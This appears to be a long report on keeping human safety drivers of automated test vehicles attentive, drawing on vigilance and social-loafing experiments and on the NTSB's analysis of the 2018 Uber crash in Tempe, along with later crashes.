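People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed more rare targets because they had become less willing to say that they saw one, not because they had become worse at telling targets from other objects. Short bursts of practice with frequent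 targets and immediate feedback restored their willingness, and the benefit carried over to periods when targets were rare and nobody gave feedback.

People who become more willing to report targets also raise more false alarms. For a safety driver, a false alarm is an unnecessary takeover, which spoils part of the test and can endanger whoever is behind if the driver brakes hard. Most employers would accept quite a few unnecessary takeovers to avoid one missed pedestrian, although the Chinese company that asked its drivers to wait and see would presumably accept fewer.

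Two driving experiments, Greenlee's 2019 study and Mishler and Chen's, provide a small accidental test of the same idea, because hazards were about twice as common in the practice drive as in the main one. In both, participants grew more reluctant to respond over the main drive. Greenlee's team found that false alarms fell along with correct detections, and suggested that people might have been adjusting to the lower rate of hazards. But sensitivity also declined in both studies, and expectations cannot explain that decline. Frequent signals are not a complete remedy either, since the students in the video experiment were shown a hazard every 40 seconds on average and still got worse.

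Frequent failures did not keep people attentive in the gauge experiments either, but the participants did not get the feedback that a screener gets. If planted failures work, that feedback may matter as much as the failures themselves.

Employers can also stage faults in training. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed the system's faults. Those who had experienced the aid's mistakes in training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, though even they did not check everything. Volvo's half-hour class resembles the training that only warned people about mistakes.

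Planted failures also change the calculation of when a look pays. Suppose that, besides real failures at a rate *λ* that each do harm *L*, the employer plants failures at a rate *μ*, and that missing one costs the driver *P*, perhaps in embarrassment or a poor review. A driver who never looks now loses *λL* + *μP* per second. Looking every *T* seconds, at an effort of *c* per look, is therefore worthwhile if

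*λL* + *μP* > *c*/*T*.

The driver in the earlier example considers missing a failure only as bad as making 1,000 looks, and has 2 seconds to catch one. In a car that fails dangerously once in 56 hours, real failures provide just 1 percent of the incentive this driver needs to watch. If missing a planted failure feels as bad as missing a real one, the employer has to plant one about every 34 minutes, or 14 in an eight-hour shift. If it feels ten times as bad, one or two a shift are enough. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a few planted failures that drivers take seriously could work as well as many that they don't. The calculation concerns the choice to watch, so it applies to complacency but doesn't apply to a driver who wants to watch and is losing alertness.

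It also assumes that drivers cannot tell a planted failure from a real one. Baggage screening can meet this condition because an artificial gun in an X-ray image is harmless and looks just like a real one. But nobody can responsibly make a car drive at a pedestrian to test whether the driver is paying attention. A company could make the car drift slightly in its lane on an empty road, or omit a vehicle from the display of what the car has detected. Drivers would then practice catching mild faults, and might come to assume that all faults are mild. The drift in Volvo's second experiment was a mild fault, and it did not prepare every driver for the obstacle that followed. Companies should stage realistic emergencies on a closed track, but drivers there know that something is likely to happen.

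### Which kinds of work compete with watching?

Very little of this has been tested on real roads. Cabrall and colleagues searched the research literature for advice on keeping people attentive or engaged while they supervise automation, and kept 34 publications. Many were about drones, and others were about pilots, air traffic control, power stations or missile defence. Two were about cars, and one of those used a rather abstract decision task. The search terms did not mention driving, so the count understates how much driving research exists. However, most of the driving experiments they discuss elsewhere in the survey took place in simulators.

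The advice was hard to classify. Three researchers sorted the 34 publications by their main recommendation, such as automating less, training people better or designing clearer displays, and all three agreed on only six. The most common recommendations included using automation less of the time and giving people displays that help them understand it. *Adaptive Task Allocation Preferences in Different Workload Scenarios in Driving Automation Systems* notes that little is known about the benefits of passing tasks between driver and car, even though doing so has improved performance with many other machines.

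On present evidence, driving manually during quiet stretches is probably the best use of a bored supervisor's time, because it keeps their eyes on the road and uses the same skills as a takeover. Occasional spoken questions may also help if they are easy and the driver is free to ignore them. A task that is continuous, relies on memory or draws the eyes from the road takes attention away from supervising, even if it makes the driver feel more alert. A more crowded route does too, because each extra car or pedestrian is another thing to check.

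Many safety drivers already record the car's mistakes as a side task. Its effect probably depends on how they do it. Describing a mistake aloud once the road is clear takes a few seconds and makes the driver think about how the car fails. Typing the note into a tablet while the car is moving takes the driver's eyes off the road just after the software has proved unreliable.

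## Does a second observer keep the first one alert?

A second person in the car could take the notes, so that the driver never has to look down at a tablet. That person might also see failures that the driver misses, keep the driver awake by talking, and make the driver less likely to pick up a phone. But these jobs may conflict. Someone who types all day sees little of the road, and someone who chats all day may distract the driver as well as keep them awake. Most of the experiments test whether a second person helps to spot failures, and several found that they added little.

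### When do two people miss the same failure?

If a driver and an observer each miss 30 percent of failures, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same failure 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses the same figures to explain the appeal of double checks. Two such people catch 91 percent of faults, and a third would raise the total to 97.3 percent.

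In a car, the misses are probably related. A parked van hides a pedestrian from both people, and both may have been on shift for the same number of hours. If they are talking, each may be looking at the other. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if one person's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same failures. When both have the same miss rate, *p*, the probability that both miss a failure is

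*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*² is the result for unrelated misses, and the other term is the increase due to correlation. When *r* is 1, the terms add up to *p*, so the second observer contributes nothing.

A companion can also change *p* itself. Conversation might lower it by keeping both people awake. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility for a task, would raise it. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the size of these effects.

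| Situation | Each person's miss rate (*p*) | Correlation (*r*) | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.3 | – | 30% |
| Two people, unrelated misses | 0.3 | 0 | 9% |
| Two people, related misses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Related misses, and each relies on the other | 0.4 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Related misses, but company keeps both alert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12% |

If each person's miss rate rises from 30 to 40 percent because they rely on each other, the gain from having two people almost disappears. With the same correlation, a pair does worse than the lone driver once each of them misses more than about 42 percent of failures. The formula also assumes that a failure does no harm if either person notices it, which is too optimistic if the person who notices cannot reach the brake.

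### Pilots and co-pilots

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, fully describes what appears to be the same experiment. In the experiment, 144 students worked on a simulated flight, either in pairs (48 pairs) or alone (48 students). They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, pressed a button at certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

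During the session, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio duties.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent, and having a second crew member made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, the pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six. Pairs probably did worse than this partly because the multiplication task took the co-pilot's eyes off the display, but a companion using a laptop in a test car is distracted in much the same way.

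Pairs were no better than individuals at resisting the wrong instructions, and participants followed 3.25 of the six on average. Explaining these errors beforehand lowered the average to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training. It did not improve performance on the unannounced events, which more closely resemble a car's silent failures.

### Why people check less with a partner

Skitka's experiment counted errors but did not record how often each person looked. In 2007 Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues measured this in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had to click on the raw data to verify the automation's decisions. People who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss its errors. Cymek notes that a poorly performing partner can have the opposite effect, because people try harder to make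 up for the partner's mistakes.

That experiment could not show whether a pair still did better than one person, because people working alone already checked nearly everything. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey examined the question with 36 people in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Each person worked for 48 minutes on three tasks at once. Participants always did two of the tasks, ordering chemicals and changing coolant, by themselves. In the third, the automation diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and announced what it would do, and the participant could verify this by opening two readings. Some participants shared the checking with a partner they had met beforehand, but the two were separated by a partition and were not allowed to talk.

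The automation made 144 decisions, all of them correct. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, while those with a partner checked only 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

The formula suggests that pairs lost some of the benefit of a second observer because each partner checked less, not because both skipped the same decisions. If a skipped check counts as a miss, people working alone missed 22 percent and people with a partner missed 41 percent. Two people who each skipped 41 percent independently would leave 17 percent of the decisions unchecked, and the real pairs left 13 percent. If each partner had checked as often as people working alone, the pairs would have left only about 5 percent unchecked.

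The advantage of having a partner also shrank during the session, which is discouraging for long shifts. People working alone checked slightly more over time, while those with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs had a clear lead for about the first eight minutes, but most of it then disappeared. With so few participants, a modest lasting gain could easily have gone undetected.

Cymek and colleagues cite a theory by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams that people loaf on a shared task when they don't expect their own effort to affect a result they care about. Loafing is therefore worse when the partner seems competent, when both people do the same thing, and when nobody can tell who did what. All of these may apply to two experienced operators watching the same road. Scott Sagan has calculated that if each added person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable, crews of two or three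 still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) has the most useful result for an employer. In two experiments, some pairs expected the researchers to evaluate only their joint performance. Members of these pairs found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Members of other pairs expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and together they did better than one person. The feedback came only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to keep them checking.

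### Two checks in a row

Two people can also check the same thing one after the other, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. In 2022 Cymek and Manzey published two experiments in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Participants who could not see their partner's verdicts worked as hard as people who checked alone. Those who checked second and could see the verdicts of an almost faultless partner checked much less and missed more defects, and they did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Even so, pairs in both experiments found more defects than individuals.

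Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. About 60 people in each experiment searched 320 grainy images for hidden letter Es, which stood for tumours. Only one image in ten contained any. People working alone found 40 percent of the letters. When partners could not see each other's results, pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 65 percent expected from two people working independently. When the second inspectors could see their partner's marks, they spent less time on each image than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. After the partner's marks stopped appearing, pairs still found 67 percent of the letters.

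These pairs may have done so well because they had no other tasks, and the same may be true of the people who watched only the gauges in 1993. A driver and an observer who both only watch the road might therefore keep more of the benefit than the pairs in the simulated chemical plant did. However, a hidden letter stays on the screen, so two inspectors give it twice as much search time, whereas a pedestrian who steps into the road is visible to both people during the same few seconds. The pairs in the image experiments also made more false alarms, averaging 3 per pair in one experiment and 4.3 in the other, compared with 1.6 for someone alone in both. In a car, more false alarms would mean more unnecessary takeovers.

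A safety driver works with an automated partner, the driving system, which has already examined the road and acted on what it found. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested how working with a robot affects human effort. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. All of them first watched a robot arm called Panda appear to photograph and inspect some boards. Some students then worked alone, while the others received boards on which Panda had already marked defects. Its marks were correct for the first 240 boards, but it missed five defects among the last 80.

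Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards, spent about the same time on them, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suggest that people who worked with the robot were looking without fully taking in what they saw.

In another experiment that Skitka reports, people with an automated aid missed 2.4 of six events that it failed to announce, while people without one missed only 0.2. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility missed more. The driver of an automated car may therefore have already handed some responsibility to the car before a human observer gets in.

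### Is two-person checking better in practice?

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, in aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. They concluded that two people were no better than one at detecting errors in any of them. Cymek is less negative about the chemical-plant experiments, where some pairs did have an advantage, and the review appeared before the 2024 image experiments. The evidence fits the narrower conclusion that a second person helps only if both people keep working as though they were alone.

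Employers find independent checks hard to arrange. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) describes a hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses followed the rules on double-checking medicines more than 90 percent of the time, but checked independently of each other in only 1 percent of cases. Where double-checking was compulsory, the study found no significant link between it and medication errors.

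A second observer does seem to be more useful when the two people check independently. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Conversation might help keep a driver and a companion awake, but it also makes their checks less independent.

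### Someone to talk to

The loafing experiments provide little evidence about whether company keeps an observer alert. In the 2016 experiment, a partition separated the partners and they were not allowed to talk, so they shared the responsibility but got no stimulation from each other. That stimulation was part of the reason Ryan Kelley, the former Uber operator, valued his co-pilot.

The presence of other people can improve performance even if they do not help, an effect psychologists call social facilitation. Skitka describes a 1920 experiment in which 93 percent of participants produced more word associations with others present than when alone. But people often do worse in company when a task is complex or unfamiliar. Robert Zajonc's 1965 explanation was that company strengthens whatever a person is already most inclined to do. If so, company might strengthen a driver's habit of scanning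 the road, or a habit of leaving the driving to the car.

When Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski had people look for brief flashes on a computer screen, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Having company did not make up for the loss of individual responsibility in that study. The result is discouraging for supervising automated vehicles, which also consists of watching.

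In a trial of a talking assistant by Cockram's team, all 40 participants had a trained safety driver beside them for the whole 50 minutes. The researchers concluded that a two-minute conversation with the assistant still made people more alert. If the safety driver had otherwise kept quiet, this suggests that having someone in the next seat was not enough to keep people feeling alert.

Talking can help or harm, depending on how much of the driver's attention it takes. Mishler and Chen's easy quiz questions helped, but phone calls do harm. A passenger who is watching the road can see a difficult junction coming and stop talking, which a caller can't do. But two people absorbed in a story may both miss the same cyclist, which raises the correlation in the formula as well as the miss rate.

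So an observer would ideally talk a little, often about nothing important, and stop well before anything complicated happens. Few people could keep that up with the same colleague for eight hours. After some weeks together, a pair may have little left to say, or may have become such good friends that they talk too much.

### A witness

A companion can also see what the driver is doing, which might prevent the most obvious lapses, such as using a phone. The 2018 feedback experiment supports this, because participants who expected individual feedback did not loaf. In Cymek's 2024 image search, first inspectors who knew their partner would see their marks spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone. The difference just missed statistical significance.

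Being watched does not always keep people alert, though. Some of the students in Skitka's crew experiment were told that they must verify every instruction from the automated aid. Adding a co-pilot who knew the same rule did not reduce the number of wrong instructions that crews followed. The Google volunteer who turned round to look for a laptop knew that a camera was recording him. A colleague may be a weaker deterrent than a camera if the two people like each other, or if both would rather look at their phones.

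A second observer can also judge only visible behavior, such as whether the driver has put a phone away, and cannot tell whether the driver is taking in the road. The students who worked with the robot would have looked diligent to anyone sitting beside them.

### Taking over the notes

If side duties such as typing take the driver's eyes off the road, the driver should see more when a companion does them instead. This benefit does not depend on the companion being alert or on the two getting along. Social loafing does not remove it either, because the two people are no longer doing the same task.

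A companion who takes notes has less attention left for watching the car. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues found in *Harmful Help* that team members who backed up their teammates neglected their own work. An employer who counts the note-taker as a full second observer overlooks the attention that note-taking uses. The problem is worst just after the car makes a mistake, because the note-taker then has something to write down and the car may be about to make another mistake.

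Two qualified drivers can relieve each other more fully by changing seats. The one who has been watching could then take notes for half an hour, the time Mackworth's participants needed to recover. But taking notes is not the same as resting, and neither driver would be a full-time second observer.

### Which arrangements keep the benefit?

Individual feedback has the best experimental support. Real failures are too rare to provide much of it, but planted failures could. Each person could press a separate button on noticing a failure, out of the other's sight, so the employer would know who caught it. The employer could also use the two records to estimate *p* and *r* for its own crews. If a driver and an observer each miss 20 of 100 planted failures, and both miss the same 12, then *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5.

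Separate duties should reduce loafing too, because each person's contribution is then unique. The driver might watch the road ahead while the observer watches the pavements and side streets. Greenlee's participants caught more hazards when they knew which side of the road to watch, so a smaller area might make each person better at the job. But with only one person watching each place, the pair gives up the chance of a second catch in the hope of a lower *p* in the formula. The overall effect on safety would need to be measured. A pair could also keep some overlap in the direction from which the worst collisions are likely to come.

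An observer who sees a failure must also be able to do something about it. Airlines developed crew resource management, or teamwork training, after investigators found crews at fault in accidents. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, of NASA and San Jose State University, explain that it includes making sure pilots draw on their teammates' opinions. Inquiries into major rail accidents have likewise cited differences in authority as a reason crews communicate badly. A junior note-taker may hesitate to tell an experienced driver that the car is about to hit something, particularly if recent warnings were unnecessary.

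A spoken warning may come too late even if the observer gives it immediately. On the Volvo test track, the driver had about 1.6 seconds after the obstacle appeared before hard braking could no longer stop the car in time. If an observer needs one second to recognise the obstacle and half a second to shout, the driver has about a tenth of a second left to react. An observer with a brake pedal or a stop button has as much time as the driver. For sudden hazards, the observer's ability to stop the car therefore matters more than a good working relationship with the driver. A spoken warning may be enough when the car is drifting slowly or approaching a junction it has handled badly before.

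If both people have brakes, each could wait for the other to act, as some of the Volvo drivers waited for the car. The safest rule is probably that either person stops the car as soon as they have a doubt, without checking what the other is doing, and that nobody has to justify an unnecessary stop. This rule would spoil some tests, so a company that wants to see what its software does next may be reluctant to adopt it.

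## What do crashes with a lone safety driver show?

Experiments with pairs cannot show what happens when an employer takes the second person out of a real car, as Uber did in the autumn of 2017. About five months later, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

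### From two operators to one

Uber called the second operator in its cars the event tagger. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes how the driver called out what was ahead, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, and the tagger checked on a laptop whether the software had detected it. This gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road, and a partner who would notice if the calls stopped.

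In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed a tablet that let an operator log an event with one or two touches. Uber told the NTSB that combining the jobs let it run more test cars. Some employees had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that lone drivers would typically supervise only more mature software, and that his fellow trainers were very uneasy about the change.

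Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the crash, began her training as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a bonus for her work in late 2017.

### Thirty-nine minutes

By the night of 18 March 2018, Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times with the software driving. Her personal phone began streaming a television talent show at 9.16pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The car crashed at 9.58pm, after 39 minutes on the road.

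The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes. The NTSB found from the video that Vasquez spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

Vasquez had to take over only once on the drive before the crash, a little over 19 minutes earlier, when the software signalled that it was switching off. She took control three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and soon switched the software back on. A year earlier, drivers of Uber's cars in Tempe had to intervene far more often. As far as the records show, Vasquez could have handled everything before the crash without watching the road, because the one takeover came with a warning.

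Vasquez told investigators that her phone had been in her bag and that she had been looking at the tablet. The tablet's records show that she did not touch it after that takeover. Green reports in *Death By Uber 4* that she has also said she was checking Slack, a messaging app, for work.

### The last six seconds

The table combines the car's data with the video of Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
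|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicts no collision | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Identifies a bicycle in its path, but holds back braking for one second | |
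| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Every time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms. The alert came so late that the system in effect failed silently.

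Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it is still more direct evidence about what could have prevented this crash than anything known about a second operator.

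### How long would an attentive driver have had?

When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a bend under an overpass, where even an attentive driver might not have been looking towards her. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres away. The NTSB calculated that a driver could still have stopped in time by braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

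The lower figure seems too strict. Both deadlines roughly match the time left before impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. At 44 miles an hour (19.7 metres per second) and the 0.92 g of braking that police measured, the stopping distance is about 21 metres. The car would have taken 2.7 seconds to cover the other 53 metres, so the driver had nearly a second longer than the NTSB calculated.

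That second matters if supervisors react more slowly than drivers. Green's *Death By Uber 3* cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle pulled into the car's lane. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds. A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds would have missed the NTSB's deadline but narrowly met the later one.

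Marc Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, argues that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg and that a supervisor was even less likely to avoid her. The Volvo track experiments, in which some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, give his argument some support. But Herzberg was easier to see than she appears in the dark dashcam video. When police re-enacted the scene four nights later, an officer in the same car, driving slowly, could see a stand-in from 194 metres away. Even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact. An attentive supervisor would probably have had a good, though not certain, chance of saving Herzberg's life.

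### The NTSB's reasoning

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that operators become more complacent as automation gets better.

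This conclusion comes mostly from earlier research, including the 1993 gauge experiments. The crash fits that research but is weak independent evidence for it. A 2020 simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Green describes, is better evidence. Supervisors stayed alert and braked in time when the simulated car sometimes failed to detect a crossing pedestrian. But when the car missed only one pedestrian, at the end, most of the supervised cars hit that pedestrian.

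According to the NTSB, the second operator had provided redundancy as another person who could detect a hazard and act on it. The second operator had also reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Removing that person gave the driver more to do, because a lone operator had to look away from the road at least occasionally to use the tablet.

Vasquez therefore had more duties than the drivers who had worked with a tagger, and the added duties did not keep her attention on the road. This counts against any simple claim that a busier job keeps a supervisor alert. But her extra duty was to log unusual events, and she logged only one on the whole drive. This task gave her almost nothing to do while the car drove well, so the crash is weak evidence of how she would have coped with steady work. If she was checking work messages, the case against extra duties is stronger.

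Every Uber car had a camera facing the driver, so the company could have checked what its operators were doing. Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber could not produce records showing when it had checked for phone use.

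In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg accused Uber, as well as its operator, of complacency. By his account, Uber decided it could do without an observer because the car was performing well and logging had become easier.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two operators back in each car. The one in the passenger seat logged events and helped monitor the road and the software, so the driver only had to watch and take over when needed.

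A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from 10 hours a shift to four, with a compulsory break after two. Operators had at least 30 hours of new training, which included how to communicate with each other. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

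The NTSB wrote that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the oversight failures. It also recommended that regulators require and review developers' safety plans, a recommendation that BTW Media (2026) lists as still open in July 2026. Uber made many changes at once and tested on a short, slow route, so its later record could not show how much the second operator contributed.

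### Would a second operator have prevented the crash?

The details of the crash make it a less obvious example of failing vigilance, though people often take it as proof that nobody should supervise a test car alone. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Vasquez had had the chance to sleep for seven hours and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. She yawns occasionally in the video, but people also yawn when they are bored.

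The show also started before the car reached the road, so her attention cannot have lapsed only because she had been supervising the car for too long. Her longest look away came about 15 minutes into the drive, so a rest or a shorter shift would probably not have helped. Complacency built up over 73 uneventful laps is a better explanation, but some people would look at a phone during a dull job whether or not they trusted the machine.

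A second operator might have stopped her from using the phone at all. Two other Uber operators who lost their jobs for taking photographs while supervising told Wired that they would not have done so with a second person in the car. One of them, Adam Caplinger, took his photograph at a red light on his first day alone. Video showed that he kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. The other, Flavio Beltran, had designed the office poster that warned operators not to use their phones. Both had an interest in blaming the policy of using one operator per car, but Caplinger had reported himself, which makes his account more credible.

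Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Its cars had two operators in some of those months and one in others, so the total does not show whether working alone made phone use more common. A monthly breakdown might, if Uber checked equally often throughout. A second operator would probably also have reported some violations that the cameras recorded but nobody reviewed.

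If Vasquez had used her phone anyway, a tagger would have had to see Herzberg and warn Vasquez. Suppose the tagger recognised the danger one second after the car reached the straight and needed half a second to shout. By the stopping-distance calculation above, Vasquez would have had 1.2 seconds to look up, understand and brake. She might have managed it, but a tagger looking at a laptop could easily have been a second late. Two people can also come to rely on each other, as in the experiments on social loafing.

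One death is also too few to compare the two ways of staffing a fleet, because a fatal crash could easily have happened under either. If the risk with Uber's lone operators averaged one death over those five months, the chance of at least one death would have been 63 percent (1 − *e*⁻¹). If second operators had halved that risk, the chance would still have been 39 percent.

Minor damage was more frequent and might have been a better guide to the risk. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, complained in an email to executives that the cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He urged them to put a second operator back in each car and to run far fewer cars. Somebody inside the company had therefore seen the risk, but executives had little time to act on his warning before the crash.

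### Cause and blame

Green agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but is astonished that it named Vasquez as the probable cause of the crash and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that this makes no sense if people are bound to become complacent when they supervise a reliable machine. Uber also had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash. Green suspects that safety agencies use "probable cause" for whatever happened last before an accident, which usually means blaming the person at the controls. He also holds Herzberg partly responsible, because she crossed in front of an approaching car.

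The objection is fair when applied to Uber, because an employer that knows how people respond to reliable automation should expect some of its operators to stop watching. But Green goes too far in treating Vasquez's behaviour as inevitable. Research on complacency can predict that supervisors will look at the road less, but not that any particular one will stream a television show. Beltran, who had lost his own job over a photograph, considered what Vasquez did far worse. The NTSB also says that it does not assign fault, although readers may well take "probable cause" to mean blame.

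About a year after the crash, prosecutors announced that they would not charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether an attentive supervisor would have stopped in time.

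### A driver asleep

Three months after Herzberg's death, a Waymo minivan with a lone safety driver hit the central barrier of a freeway near its office in Mountain View, California. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays an account that two people familiar with the crash gave to The Information, a technology news site. The driver appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. His foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software, and he slept through a bell and another audible alert. Nobody was hurt.

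The software had not failed. It would presumably have kept driving if the driver had not switched it off, so the car would have been safer without him that night. The car sounded two alerts, but they offered little protection because the only person who could respond was asleep.

This crash is better evidence for having a companion than the Tempe crash is. A person in the next seat would probably have noticed the driver nodding off and could have woken him, or kept him awake by talking. Waymo drew the same conclusion and began sending out two drivers on night shifts. A camera that detects closed eyes or a shorter drive might also have worked. It is not known how much the driver had slept beforehand, so he may have nodded off more from lack of sleep than from lack of stimulation.

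### Crashes since 2018

Since 2018, many automated vehicles have crashed with a safety driver on board, but public reports seldom include what the driver was doing. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to US regulators between July 2021 and June 2025. In 21 of them, a car or other light vehicle with a safety driver drove forward into something while the software was still in control. Fourteen hit a stationary object or something similar, four hit a pedestrian or an animal, and three hit a parked vehicle. In 10 other forward collisions, the safety driver had deliberately switched the software off before the impact.

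The 21 crashes are the cases most likely to involve inattentive safety drivers, because nobody took over before the impact. But Espeland's figures do not show where the drivers were looking or whether they were alone. About a third of the crashes involved debris on the road, which an attentive driver can also miss.

Two Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, in July 2025 and January 2026 had a different cause. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in each case a remote operator took control while a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. One car mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Engadget does not suggest that either monitor was inattentive. The monitors may have hesitated to overrule a colleague who was driving, which would be a new version of the problem in which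 two people each wait for the other to act.

The most suggestive recent case is Avride, which offers automated rides through Uber. In May 2026 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* reports 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit stationary objects. A trained operator was in the driver's seat each time, but only one of the crash reports mentioned an attempt to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026).

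Inattention could explain this, as The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers* speculates. The operators may also have had too little time to react, or have trusted the car to correct itself, as many of the Volvo drivers did. Avride says that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users set off many of them. According to the recall report, the software was at fault because it could steer wrongly with high confidence. NHTSA has watched videos of the crashes but not released them. Crash reports also leave out the failures that Avride's operators caught in time, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of failures the operators missed.

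## How are test fleets staffed and supervised now?

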